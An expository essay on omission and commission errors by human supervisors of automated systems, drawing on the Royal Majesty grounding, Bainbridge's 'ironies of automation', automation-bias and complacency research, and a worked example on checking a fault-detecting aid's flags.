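# Omission and commission errors by human supervisors of automated systems, and what training does about them

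## The two errors and the supervisor's job

Automated systems do much of the routine work of flying aircraft, running chemical plants, navigating ships and reading medical images. A human supervisor monitors such a system or reviews its output and can step in, but does not do the task by hand. Researchers distinguish two kinds of supervisor error. In an omission error, the supervisor misses a fault because the system did not flag it. In a commission error, the supervisor acts on a wrong alert, diagnosis or recommendation without checking it, or despite evidence against it. Training is often recommended for both, but researchers disagree about how much it helps.

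### The Royal Majesty

The grounding of the cruise ship Royal Majesty began as an omission error. On 9 June 1995 the ship left Bermuda for Boston. Late the next evening, with 1,509 people aboard, it ran onto a shoal about ten miles east of Nantucket Island, 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. No one was injured, but damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the voyage in *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997).

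About 52 minutes after the ship left port, the cable to its GPS antenna came loose. The receiver lost the satellite signals and switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from heading and speed since the last known point and doesn't correct for wind or current. It chirped for one second, much like a wristwatch alarm, and from then on showed two small abbreviations, SOL and DR. But the receiver was in the chart room behind the bridge console, and the installer had not connected its switch for an external alarm. The autopilot kept steering by the estimated positions as though they came from satellites. Wind and sea pushed the ship steadily to the west-southwest, but the map on the console showed it exactly on course.

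The officers had an alarm for bad position data. The autopilot kept its own dead-reckoning estimate of the ship's position and sounded a loud alarm whenever this differed from the GPS position by more than 200 metres. On earlier voyages, when the GPS signal became unreliable for a few minutes, the map had jumped about and the alarm had usually gone off. This time the GPS receiver was also dead-reckoning, from the same compass and speed readings as the autopilot, so the two positions agreed all the way to the shoal and the alarm could not go off.

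The officers had other evidence available. The ship carried a second position receiver, Loran-C, which uses radio stations on land, and the NTSB found no sign that it had malfunctioned. Two officers testified that they had compared it with the GPS from time to time, but the NTSB concluded that nobody was making deliberate cross-checks. The depth alarm was set to zero, its harbour setting, although the officers said they normally set it to 3 metres. At 3 metres, it might have sounded as much as 40 minutes before the grounding. The master also required his officers to plot the ship's position by hand every hour, but they took the coordinates from the GPS, so the plots did not provide an independent check.

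The crew failed to notice the fault for more than 34 hours, even though the evidence became harder to miss near land. The chief officer saw a radar echo about where the map led him to expect the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes, and he assumed it was that buoy without checking by eye. It was probably a different buoy, which marks a wreck. The second officer, who relieved him, told the master he had seen the next buoy in the lane when he had not. Lookouts reported a yellow light, then several high red lights, then blue and white water dead ahead. The second officer acknowledged the reports but did nothing about them.

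The NTSB named several causes: the officers' overreliance on the automation, the cruise line's failure to train them adequately in it, defects in the design of the equipment and its procedures, and the second officer's inaction. We cannot tell from one accident how much each of these mattered. The second officer had received three weeks of on-the-job instruction under routine conditions, and the NTSB thought he had probably had very little practice in recognising malfunctions. That is a reasonable argument for better training, but training would not have fixed the alarm, which was unable to sound.

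### Watching a task and doing it

In his short essay *Automation*, Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, divides supervision into six functions: planning, programming the machine, monitoring it, diagnosing problems, intervening, and learning from experience. On the Royal Majesty, the planning and programming were finished before the ship reached open water. The watch officers then had mostly to monitor, and they could not diagnose a fault or intervene if they had not noticed it.

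It is tempting to think of monitoring as the easy part of the old job, with the hard parts removed. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued the opposite, and her paper is still the best short account of why. A person who controls a process by hand keeps looking at the important readings, because the next action depends on them. Abnormal values turn up in the course of the work. A supervisor has to look at the same readings for no immediate purpose, and almost always finds them normal. As Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, put it in summarising earlier laboratory work, even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention on a source where very little happens for more than about half an hour. (The figure comes from very sparse displays. A ship's bridge offers more to do, so nobody should read it as a stopwatch for watch officers.)

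The usual answer is to add an automatic alarm, but Bainbridge asks who notices when the alarm is not working properly. Another traditional answer is to make the supervisor keep a log, but she observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Twelve years later, the officers of the Royal Majesty were copying coordinates from a small screen that also displayed the letters SOL and DR. All of them knew what the letters meant, but each testified that he had not seen them.

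Doing the task also keeps a person ready to do it. Bainbridge described process operators who came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. They built up a set of predictions and decisions about the process, which is more useful than a list of readings and takes time to acquire. A supervisor who must suddenly take over starts without it. Manual skill also fades without use, and takeover usually comes when something has gone wrong and the work calls for more skill than average.

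The last difficulty she raises is whether a person can judge the computer's decisions. Organisations often install a computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more into account. The person therefore cannot recompute each decision as it comes, and can only ask whether the result looks acceptable. But if human judgement was too weak to make the decision, it is not obvious why it should be strong enough to approve it. The problem is worst when the supervisor has no separate source of information. An officer with a working Loran-C receiver can check the autopilot by walking to the chart room and comparing two positions.

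### Alerting and recommending

An aid is an automated system that helps its supervisor by alerting, recommending or both. Alerting means signalling that something needs attention, and recommending means giving a diagnosis or a course of action. A smoke detector only alerts. Many aids do both, including those in the simulated control room that Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) used for their experiments in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*. Participants supervised the life-support system of a space capsule, and a master alarm came on when a fault occurred. One version of the aid added a diagnosis, such as a leaking valve. A second version also listed actions for the participant to carry out. A third carried out the actions itself once the participant had confirmed the plan.

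When the alerting function fails to signal a fault, the likely result is an omission error, because the supervisor has to notice the fault without being prompted. A wrong recommendation gives the supervisor a definite statement to accept or reject, and the likely result is a commission error. False alarms belong with wrong recommendations, even though they come from the alerting function, because they also give the supervisor false information and invite a response to it.

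The two terms come from a research programme that the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka ran with NASA in the 1990s. In *Automation*, a final report to the agency, Skitka defines omission errors as cases where people fail to notice a problem because an aid fails to detect it. People also miss problems without automation, so a miss can be attributed to the aid only if the same person would probably have caught the problem unaided. To test for this, Skitka had one group of students do a simulated flight task with an aid and another group do it without one. She defines commission errors as cases where people follow an automated directive or warning without verifying it against other available information, or despite other information that contradicts it. Commission errors can't be compared between the two groups in this way, because the unaided group has no automated directives or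 warnings to follow.

Skitka scored both errors in a session of 100 events, such as a gauge moving into its red zone. On six events the aid stayed silent, and on six others it gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted. She had told the students that the instruments were always right but the aid was not. If a student did nothing when the aid was silent about an event, she counted an omission error. Any response, even an incorrect one, showed that the student had noticed the event. If a student followed a wrong instruction, she counted a commission error.

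The Royal Majesty accident does not fit neatly into either category. After the antenna failed, no audible alarm reached the officers and they did nothing for more than a day, a textbook omission error. By the last watch, though, the second officer was also accepting the wrong position on the map even though lookouts gave him reasons to doubt it, which is much closer to a commission error. Long accidents probably often follow this pattern, because a fault that nobody notices keeps producing wrong outputs for people to accept.

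### Automation bias and complacency

Mosier and Skitka saw one habit behind both errors. *Automation Bias*, a study of airline pilots by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, uses the term "automation bias" for omission and commission errors that result from using automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The heuristic, or mental shortcut, is to rely on the aid's message, or the lack of one, instead of looking at the instruments and weighing them up. Taken literally, this definition makes the errors themselves the bias. It is more useful to call the habit automation bias, because a supervisor who never checks anything has the habit even on days when the aid happens to be right.

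Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, count a wrong decision as automation bias only if evidence against the aid was available. A pilot who follows a faulty navigation instruction while the flight instruments visibly disagree may be showing the bias, but not if nothing contradicts the instruction. This seems right, and it protects supervisors from blame for errors they had no means of catching. People can still disagree about what counts as available. On the Royal Majesty, for example, the Loran-C receiver was a short walk from the console, and the NTSB criticised the layout for making officers leave their seats to check it.

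Jovchevski and colleagues then divide the bias into two forms, according to what the person knew. In the weak form, people follow the aid without checking readily accessible evidence. In the strong form, they know of the contrary evidence and follow the aid anyway. The chief officer's error with the buoy looks like the weak form. The second officer's error looks more like the strong form because he had heard the lookouts' reports, though nobody can now establish what he made of them.

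Complacency means monitoring an automated system less than the situation requires. It overlaps heavily with the weak form of automation bias, and some researchers doubt that it is a real phenomenon. The definition is hard to apply because someone has to judge how much monitoring the situation required, and after a grounding the judgment always seems to be that the supervisor should have done more.

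### Verification and reliability

Verification means checking the aid's output against independent information before accepting it. That independence is crucial, as the hourly plots on the Royal Majesty show. In the space-capsule simulation, researchers can observe verification directly because the necessary readings stay hidden until the participant clicks on a tank, a flow meter or a history graph, which then opens for ten seconds. Confirming a diagnosis usually takes two to four such readings, depending on the fault. The verification score is the share of the necessary readings that a participant opened before accepting the diagnosis, so someone who needed four and opened three scores 75%.

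With a measure like this, an experimenter can distinguish people who did not look at the readings from people who looked and followed the aid anyway. But Manzey and colleagues found signs of a third route to commission errors, in which participants open the right readings but do not take in what they show. The measure wrongly counts these participants as having fully verified the aid.

Reliability is the share of cases in which the aid is right, but a single figure may not show how often the aid handles an event correctly. Skitka described her aid as 94% reliable in notifying students of events and 94% reliable in the instructions it gave. It handled 88 of the 100 events correctly, because it missed six events and gave wrong instructions for six others. Supervisors also may not know how reliable their aid is. On average, the students estimated that each function was about 82% reliable or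 a little lower.

### A thousand cases

The two errors behave differently. Suppose, for example, that an aid inspects 1,000 pumps, 50 of which are faulty, and recommends shutting down each pump it flags. It flags 45 of the faulty pumps and misses 5. It also flags 19 pumps that have no fault.

| | Faulty | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 45 | 19 | 64 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 931 | 936 |
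| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

A supervisor who always follows the aid will shut down 45 faulty pumps and leave 931 sound ones running. Those 976 correct decisions out of 1,000 give an accuracy of 97.6%, which is also the aid's reliability. The remaining 24 decisions are 5 omission errors and 19 commission errors. Most people would call this a good aid and consider following it blindly a fairly successful policy.

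Suppose the supervisor tries to catch the errors by inspecting pumps, and an inspection always shows whether the aid was right. Of the 64 flagged pumps, 19 are false flags, so the supervisor finds one about every 3.4 inspections (64/19). Of the 936 unflagged pumps, 5 are misses, so finding one takes about 187 inspections (936/5). At five minutes each, inspecting every flagged pump takes a little over five hours and removes all 19 commission errors, which raises accuracy to 99.5%. Removing the last 5 errors takes another 78 hours and makes the aid pointless, because the supervisor has to inspect all 1,000 pumps.

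These figures also affect what supervisors learn from experience. A supervisor who starts checking flags will probably find a mistake by the aid within the first few, which is a good reason to keep checking. But a supervisor who inspects 100 randomly chosen unflagged pumps has a 57% chance of finding nothing wrong with any of them. If so, the natural conclusion is that the inspections were a waste of time, and for those 100 pumps that is correct. Training against omission errors therefore has to establish a habit that people have very little reason to keep in their daily work.

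Finding the faults an aid misses gets harder as the aid improves. If the aid missed only one faulty pump instead of five, a supervisor would need to inspect all 932 unflagged pumps to be sure of finding it. Bainbridge argued that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training, because operators get so little practice on the job.

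The figure of 187 assumes that the supervisor searches at random. Suppose that four of the five misses were among 80 pumps of an old design, on which the aid performs badly. A supervisor who knew this would find one miss for every 20 old pumps inspected. Knowing where an aid tends to fail silently could therefore help a supervisor far more than a general instruction to stay alert. The officers of the Royal Majesty, for example, probably did not know that their alarm could not detect a GPS receiver that had switched to dead reckoning.

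Commission errors are easier to address, at least in this example. The flag itself marks the moment to check, so training can attach the habit to a definite event, and checks find mistakes often enough to reward the habit. But some supervisors check, see the contrary evidence and still follow the aid, so their errors don't come from checking too little. The low figure of 3.4 inspections per error found also depends on the aid being wrong in 30% of its flags. If there were one false flag instead of 19, the supervisor would have to check 46 flagged pumps to find it, 45 of them correctly flagged.

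## Four views of why supervisors err

The pump example shows how likely a check is to find an error, but not why supervisors skip checks or ignore what they find. Researchers have offered four main explanations. Supervisors may never have seen the aid fail, other tasks may take their attention, checking a reliable machine may not be worth the effort, or they may no longer be able to do the work themselves. More than one explanation can be true at once, and the psychologist Dietrich Manzey has contributed to research on the first two. But the explanations lead to different advice about training.

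### Inexperience with failures

A supervisor who starts work with a good aid mostly sees it succeed. The supervisor may have read in the manual that the aid misses some faults, but has to weigh that one sentence against weeks of experience. If this is why supervisors stop checking, the remedy is failure exposure, in which they train with the aid while it fails. A briefing is cheaper, but it only tells them that the aid can fail.

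In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained 24 participants, some of whom encountered faults that the aid missed, while the others were only warned that failures might occur. Both groups knew that the aid was fallible, so any advantage for the first group had to come from something that the warning left out. This could be what a failure looks like to the operator, or which reading would have revealed it.

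In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey varied how long participants worked with an aid before it failed, and whether the failure was their first or second. Failures affected participants more strongly than correct performance did. This makes failure exposure practical for training, because a course cannot reproduce years of work with an aid but may not need to if one failure outweighs many uneventful hours.

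If inexperience is the cause, exposing supervisors to failures should work better than briefing them, and it should help most with very reliable aids, whose supervisors might otherwise wait years for a first failure. This explanation would be weaker if people who had seen failures did no better than people who had only heard about them, or if the benefit disappeared after a run of correct outputs. People may also learn only about the kind of failure they saw. Bahner and colleagues found some evidence of this, since experiencing missed alarms reduced omission errors but not commission errors. Trainers would then have to stage every important kind of failure, but they can only stage the ones they know about.

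Exposure to the wrong kind of failure might even do harm. On earlier voyages of the Royal Majesty, GPS trouble had usually set off the alarm, so the officers may well have learned to expect that they would notice bad position data. Training could also cause under-reliance, in which supervisors reject or ignore correct output. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising the rate of computer failure to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting the system. She was writing about failures during real work, but a training session with several failures in an hour could have the same effect.

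### Competition for attention

In 2010, the psychologist Raja Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the experiments on both errors in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*. They concluded that both experts and novices make these errors, that simple practice does not cure complacency, and that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias. They explained the errors mainly in terms of attention. In the experiments, complacency appeared mainly when people had to do manual tasks while supervising the automation, so that the two competed for attention.

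Their model starts with "complacency potential", a tendency to monitor an aid less closely than one could. It depends partly on the person, for example on general attitudes to technology, and partly on the aid. Supervisors are more likely to develop it with an aid that is very reliable, performs consistently and does much of the job.

The effect of this tendency depends on the situation. A supervisor with a light workload may check the readings despite it. One who is tired, or has two other displays to watch, will probably take attention from the part of the job that the aid handles, because attention seems least necessary there. Parasuraman and Manzey call the result an attentional bias. The supervisor may not look at the independent readings, or may look at them without properly taking them in.

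At this point the supervisor has an incomplete picture of the system, but as long as the aid is right, a supervisor who checked nothing gets the same result as one who checked everything. An omission or commission error occurs only if the aid fails while the supervisor's attention is elsewhere.

The outcome then feeds back into the complacency potential through one of two loops. When a supervisor skips a check and sees no harm result, the saved effort makes skipping more likely. Psychologists call this learned carelessness, and it can occur without automation. Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article on the use of that word in accident investigations, describes a 2015 near miss among railway workers near Doncaster in England. They had walked back safely from their work site without having the line closed to trains, so after lunch they assumed they could do it again.

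In the other loop, the aid fails, the supervisor notices the consequences, the complacency potential falls, and checking returns. Once the aid is working correctly again, carelessness can start to rebuild. This second loop has far fewer chances to operate than the first. For 931 of the 936 unflagged pumps in the example, the supervisor benefits from not checking. Only the other 5 could restore the habit of checking, and only if someone later traces the damage to the aid's failure to flag them.

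In this model, failure exposure sets off the loop that restores checking before any real damage occurs. The model also suggests two reasons why exposure may not be enough. The effect may wear off during months in which the aid performs correctly. And even a supervisor who has learned to distrust the aid has limited attention, so checking it more often leaves less attention for other tasks.

A computer simulation supports the idea that operators can monitor poorly without being lazy or overconfident. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) represents the operator as a network of simple connected units, which has no attitudes. The simulation reproduced the decline in monitoring, as well as the effects of task complexity, variation in the aid's reliability, and handing control back to the operator from time to time. But a network can match human results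 without working the way people do.

*The Sustained Attention Paradox* takes the stronger position that perfect vigilance is fundamentally impossible. That is probably true, but training can be worthwhile without making vigilance perfect. If the automation missed five faults, for example, training that helped a supervisor catch three of them instead of one would be well worth doing.

An aid can also use up the attention it was supposed to save. *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) describes how this can happen in breast cancer screening, where software marks suspicious areas on an X-ray and a specialist decides whether to call the patient back. More sensitive software usually produces more false marks. The specialist has to spend time dismissing each one and may search the rest of the image less thoroughly, and so can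 miss a cancer without having relied on the software.

They also describe a subtler route to error. A specialist working alone might call a patient back over a borderline feature, to be safe. With the software available, the specialist may wait to see whether it marks the feature, and let the patient go if it does not. In their own study, Alberdi and colleagues found that the software increased errors by some specialists on some cases, and that this could happen even when users said they mistrusted it. Training that aims only to lower trust would not solve this.

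If competition for attention is the main cause, experts should err about as much as novices, training should help only a little or briefly, and lightening the workload or rearranging the display should help more. Evidence against this view would include trained supervisors still checking properly months later under a full workload, or people with little else to do making just as many errors. The Royal Majesty accident fits the loop of learned carelessness better than overload, because an officer on a night watch in open water does not obviously have too many tasks.

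### The cost of checking

The engineering psychologists Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to the word "complacency" in 2000 because people who rarely check a reliable machine may be using their time well, even though they will still miss some faults. A short calculation with the pumps shows why.

Let *c* be the cost of checking one unflagged pump, *L* the loss if a faulty pump goes unnoticed, and *p* the chance that an unflagged pump is faulty. A check saves *L* only when it finds a fault, so on average it saves *pL*. Checking is worthwhile if *pL* is greater than *c*, that is, if *L* is greater than *c*/*p*. In the example *p* is 5/936, so checking is worthwhile only if *L* is more than about 187 times *c*.

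At five minutes each, the checks would take nearly 16 hours. A supervisor who cannot tell the unflagged pumps apart should check them all if a missed fault would release toxic gas, but none of them if it would mean that a mechanic spends an afternoon replacing a motor. The same formula gives very different results for other groups of pumps, such as the 80 unflagged pumps of an old design, which include four of the five misses.

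| Pumps to check | Aid's errors among them | A check pays if an error costs more than | At five minutes a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 flagged | 19 | 3.4 checks | 17 minutes |
| 80 unflagged, old design | 4 | 20 checks | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 936 unflagged, all designs | 5 | 187 checks | 15.6 hours |
| 856 unflagged, other designs | 1 | 856 checks | 71 hours |

These are minimum figures, since they assume that a check always finds the fault. If checks find only half the faults, every threshold doubles. A check also takes five minutes that the supervisor could have spent on other work, and in a busy control room that may be a lot of work. Alberdi and colleagues cite Wickens and Dixon, who argue that operators often know an aid is imperfect but choose to depend on it so that they have enough mental capacity for their other tasks. Bainbridge mentions an experiment in which performance was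 worse with a computer aid than without one. The operators still made the decisions themselves, and checking the computer added to their workload.

Now suppose missing a fault is as bad as making 100 checks, and the supervisor does not know that the aid performs badly on the old design. The best policy is then to inspect none of the unflagged pumps, and a supervisor who follows it will miss all five faults. An investigator who sees only the results will count five omission errors and may well write "complacency" in the report. Aerossurance quotes Moray and Inagaki's point that the word is used "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals" when the real problem may be a badly designed system. To show that someone monitored too little, a researcher first has to work out how much monitoring would have been right.

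Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, make a broader attack on complacency, which they call a folk model, meaning an everyday explanation that people use as though it were science. They argue that the concept replaces one label with another instead of breaking the behaviour down into things researchers can measure, that no evidence could prove it false, and that people stretch it to cover situations it was never meant for. They recommend that researchers study what people do and pay less attention to states of mind that nobody can observe.

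One example of this stretching comes from British railway investigators, who, according to Aerossurance, used the category "complacency and over familiarity" for 75% of the accidents and incidents involving track workers that they examined back to 2005. It was their most common classification, although the workers were not supervising automation. The investigators also found that in more than half of the incidents, site conditions had changed from those in the safety plan. This finding is more useful because planning can be changed. Yet the recommendation Aerossurance describes was for the rail company to review how it develops its staff's leadership, people management and risk perception.

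Chiou (2024), in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, thinks that word choice helps produce this result. People who describe an accident as a human performance problem inspect the operator's training and responsibility, while those who call it an automation failure inspect the technology. Either label makes them less likely to hold the organisation or its regulator to account. She adds that operators who seem badly trained may instead have a poor interface that prevents them from learning about the system as they work. Dekker connects the habit with an old view of human error, in which systems are basically safe and unreliable people are the main threat. People who hold this view naturally try to protect the system through selection, training, procedures and discipline.

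Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) still see a place for some training. In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, they compare much of it to the bed of Procrustes, the robber of Greek legend who stretched his guests or cut off their legs to fit it. Some training cuts people down to a standard performance, and some stretches them to meet the demands of the machine. Hollnagel and Dekker mainly object to the first kind, because they think systems work only when people can adapt to what the designers failed to foresee. They accept that pilots need a good deal of the second kind to fly a modern aircraft. For the two fatal accidents of the Boeing 737 MAX, they blame the insistence that pilots who already flew older 737s needed no new training, when nobody had told those pilots about the software that pushed the nose down.

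The case against "complacency" is strong, but the calculation does not excuse every supervisor who fails to check. Suppose that comparing the GPS with the Loran-C receiver on the Royal Majesty cost $5 of an officer's time. The grounding cost about $7 million, so the comparison was worth making if it would prevent such an accident more than once in 1.4 million times. The odds were very likely better than that. But the officers may have behaved reasonably given what they believed, because they did not know *p* and had never seen a silent failure. A supervisor may also do all the work of checking while the company bears most of the loss from an accident, so skipping the check can be sensible for the supervisor but not for the company.

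The charge that no evidence could count against complacency has also weakened somewhat since 2004. The verification score from the space-capsule simulation measures what people do, much as Dekker and Hollnagel wanted. It is still difficult to set the standard for judging that behaviour. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* assigns a penalty to the way people divided their attention in a flight simulation. Participants with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than the others, but they improved over time, which is the opposite of what learned carelessness should produce. In that model the best strategy does not depend on how reliable the automation is, whereas in the pump calculation it depends directly on reliability. Anyone who calls a supervisor's monitoring optimal or complacent therefore has to defend a particular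 set of penalties.

If supervisors skip checks because they take more effort than they seem worth, then telling them to be more vigilant should have little effect, or one that wears off. Training should work when it changes how much effort a check takes or how much supervisors expect to gain from it. A supervisor who learns about the old pumps has a reason to check 80 of them and ignore the other 856, and one who learns a faster check has a lower threshold for checking any pump. The explanation would be wrong if people skipped checks that were quick and clearly worth making, such as those on flagged pumps. Experiments on wrong diagnoses have tested whether people skip such checks.

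### Loss of skill

Bainbridge's explanation starts from the supervisor's need to know what the process should be doing. This can be difficult. In a batch process, for example, the correct temperature changes from minute to minute, so a reading that was normal earlier may now be a sign of trouble. Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it. If a tank has a small leak, a controller may keep the level steady by letting in more liquid, until it can't let in any more. Someone who has only watched the level will see nothing wrong, while someone who has run the tank by hand might notice that the inlet valve is open further than it should be.

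She writes that experienced operators move a process to a new level with few adjustments and a smooth change in output, while inexperienced operators make the output swing above and below the target. After a long period of monitoring, a formerly experienced operator may perform like an inexperienced one. This makes the process harder to control and faults harder to diagnose, because if the output starts to swing after the operator takes over, the operator can't easily tell whether the cause is a fault in the plant or a clumsy last adjustment.

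Knowledge fades in a similar way. People retrieve it more easily if they use it often, and Bainbridge argues that they acquire this kind of knowledge only by using it and seeing the results. Operators who learn about a process in a classroom, without practical exercises, will probably not understand much of it or remember it for long. She reported a concern that the first automated plants depended on the skills of people who had once controlled them by hand, and that later generations of supervisors would not have those skills.

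Her remedy was for operators to practise the work itself, either by controlling the process by hand for a short period in each shift or, where that is impossible, by using a simulator. A primitive simulator is enough to teach the basic behaviour of a process, but operators need a realistic one to learn fast and accurate reactions. Pictures of the control panel can teach people to recognise some faults, though not those that show up only as changes over time. Since nobody can simulate an unknown fault, she wanted training to concentrate on general strategies for solving problems. She thought it ironic that companies train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to provide the intelligence.

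If loss of skill causes the errors, people who still do the work regularly should catch more of an aid's mistakes than people who only supervise, and the gap should widen with time away from the controls. Bainbridge supports this explanation with arguments and examples, not measured error rates. It would be weaker if people with fresh skills accepted wrong diagnoses as often as everyone else. It also doesn't fully explain omission errors, because skill helps only if the supervisor checks. The Royal Majesty's officers, for example, could have compared two positions without relearning navigation.

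### What would decide between them

Researchers can narrow down the explanations by finding out whether supervisors look at the evidence. If they don't, the cause could still be inexperience, competing tasks or the effort of checking. If they look at readings that contradict the automated aid and follow it anyway, effort is a poor explanation because they have already checked. They may have lost the skill to interpret the readings, or they may have looked at them without processing what they showed.

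A general warning that the aid can fail gives supervisors almost no information about where to look, and none of the four explanations gives much reason to expect a lasting effect from it. A briefing that names the old pumps should change supervisors' behaviour at once, without any demonstration, if they have been weighing whether checking is worth the effort, but not if they need to experience a failure before they believe in it.

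A similar ambiguity arises when the benefit of experiencing failures in one function of an aid does not carry over to another. This may be a disappointing result for training. But an alarm that misses faults is not necessarily bad at diagnosing the faults it detects, so participants who became more careful only about the alarm could have been drawing a reasonable conclusion from what they had seen. It would be more worrying if the benefit did not carry over to later failures of the same alarm.

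The effect of expertise is hard to test because experts usually have both more knowledge of the process and more experience with the automated aid. A senior operator may know the process very well, which should help to expose a wrong diagnosis, but may also have spent ten years with an aid that was nearly always right, which should encourage learned carelessness. Comparing experts with novices does not separate these effects. It would be better to compare experts who still do the work by hand with equally experienced ones who only supervise. The timing of any benefit from manual work would also help to identify its cause. If ten minutes of manual control improves monitoring during an hour-long session, the reason is probably attention, since nobody loses a skill in an hour.

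Whether redesign reduces errors more than training is partly a practical question, which researchers can test fairly by trying both on the same task and counting the same errors. Competition for attention gives the clearest reason to expect redesign to be more effective, but the other explanations also allow for it. A display that puts the independent readings next to the aid's diagnosis makes each check easier. A work schedule that has the operator take manual control for part of every shift both changes the task and trains the operator.

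## Faults that supervisors miss

A supervisor who misses a fault that an automated aid failed to flag might have missed it without the aid too. The best evidence on whether aids cause such misses therefore comes from experiments that present the same faults to people with and without an aid.

### The same six events

Skitka compared 40 students who had an automated aid with 40 who did not. Each student flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. Their main job was to use a joystick to keep an aircraft symbol lined up with a moving circle. When a gauge drifted into its red zone or the aircraft passed a coloured marker on a map, the student also had to press the right button. The aid announced these events and named the correct response, but gave no message for six of the 100 events.

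The students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these six events, or 41%, while those without it missed 0.18 of them, or 3%. (Skitka's discussion gives the aided group's accuracy as 65%, but the mean implies 59%.) The unaided students caught nearly all the events while doing the same joystick task, so the events were easy to notice, and nearly all the aided group's misses came from having the aid.

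The students underestimated the aid's reliability, as described earlier, so it seems unlikely that they made these errors because they thought too highly of it. Their view of what the aid was for may have mattered more. Students who agreed that it let them offload responsibility for the gauges and the map made more omission errors, with a correlation of 0.44. But they answered the questionnaire after the flights, so some of them may have been describing how they had worked.

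It is also unclear what the aided students did with the attention they saved. If they had stopped watching the gauges to concentrate on flying, their tracking should have improved, but Skitka found no significant difference between the groups. The groups also found the work equally difficult.

Even so, the students with the aid did better overall, averaging 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68 for the students without it. They made about 11 more correct responses than the other group on the 88 events that the aid handled correctly, and about six fewer on the 12 events where it failed. The loss came partly from omission errors and partly from following the aid's wrong instructions, of which they followed an average of 3.92 out of six. Only one student followed none of the wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

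In a second experiment, Skitka tested whether another person would catch what the first one missed. All 96 crews had the aid. In 48 of them a student worked alone, and in the other 48 two students worked together as pilot and co-pilot. The co-pilot also had to watch for events while solving multiplication problems. Crews missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events, or 31%, and pairs did no better than individuals. If two people each missed 31% of events independently, a pair would miss only about 10%. The two students were evidently missing the same events, perhaps because both were waiting for the same message. Adding a second supervisor who relies on the same aid may therefore provide much less protection than it appears to.

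### Other tasks and constant reliability

Skitka's first experiment shows that an aid can cause omission errors, but not what makes them more or less common. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had already examined two likely influences, the supervisor's other tasks and how the automation's reliability changes over time. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, they describe two experiments in which 40 people used a flight simulation for four half-hour sessions. In the main experiment, participants tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. They also had to catch any malfunctions the routine missed.

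For some participants, the automation caught the same share of malfunctions throughout, either high or low. For others, it alternated between low and high reliability every ten minutes. Participants with constant reliability detected 33% of the automation's failures, and those with variable reliability detected 82%. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes. When monitoring was their only task, people caught nearly all the failures, whether reliability was constant or variable.

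People with nothing else to do caught the failures, so the failures were visible. Tiredness cannot explain the gap between 33% and 82%, because both groups worked for the same length of time. Rarely seeing the automation fail is not enough to explain why people relax, because some people in the constant condition had automation that was unreliable from start to finish and saw it fail often. People may settle on a fixed way of dividing their attention when the automation behaves predictably, and changes in its reliability may keep disrupting that pattern.

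The effect of workload fits the view that tasks compete for attention, but it fits equally well with the view that people weigh the benefit of a check against the tasks they would neglect to make it. Someone with no other task loses nothing by looking at a gauge, so even a check that rarely finds a fault is worthwhile. Someone who is also tracking a target and managing fuel has to neglect one of those tasks for a moment. A researcher would have to vary the consequences of a missed failure while keeping the workload the same to separate the two explanations. If people then caught more of the failures with serious consequences, they would be weighing whether each check was worthwhile.

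Real automation usually fails much less often than it does in these experiments, where repeated failures remind supervisors to keep checking. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996), in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, came closer to ordinary working conditions by having the automation fail only once in a session. Among people who also had other tasks, fewer noticed the failure when it came late in the session than when it came early. An experimenter using this design needs many participants to measure a modest effect, because each person provides only one result, either noticing the failure or missing it.

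Professionals miss unflagged faults too. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, tested experienced air traffic controllers in a simulation of a future system in which pilots would share responsibility for keeping aircraft apart. An automated aid warned the controllers when two aircraft were on course to come too close. A reliable aid improved their performance and reduced their workload. But when the aid was inaccurate, they were worse at detecting one particular conflict than when they worked without it. Airline pilots also missed unannounced events in the simulator study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues.

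### Looking without noticing

Putting important readings where supervisors already look does not ensure that they take in what the readings show. Duley and colleagues (1997) tested a version of this design in *Effects of Display Superimposition on Monitoring of Automation*. They laid the automated monitoring display over the tracking display, so that a person following the target was also looking at the gauges. People still monitored the automation poorly.

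Radiologists can miss unexpected objects in a scan even when they use no automated aid. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026) recounts an experiment in which researchers inserted a picture of a gorilla, about the size of a matchbook, into a chest scan. Of the radiologists searching the scan for lung nodules, 83% failed to report the gorilla, and many of them had looked straight at it. The search for nodules determined what they treated as relevant. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness, and it also affects findings that matter to the patient. Shin cites a study in which 11 of 12 ophthalmologists missed signs of iron toxicity when asked whether the patient had melanoma.

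Some omission errors may be ordinary misses that people would make in any narrow task. An aid can narrow the task further because its alerts mark which items need attention. A supervisor working through flagged items may look straight at an unflagged one without considering whether anything is wrong with it.

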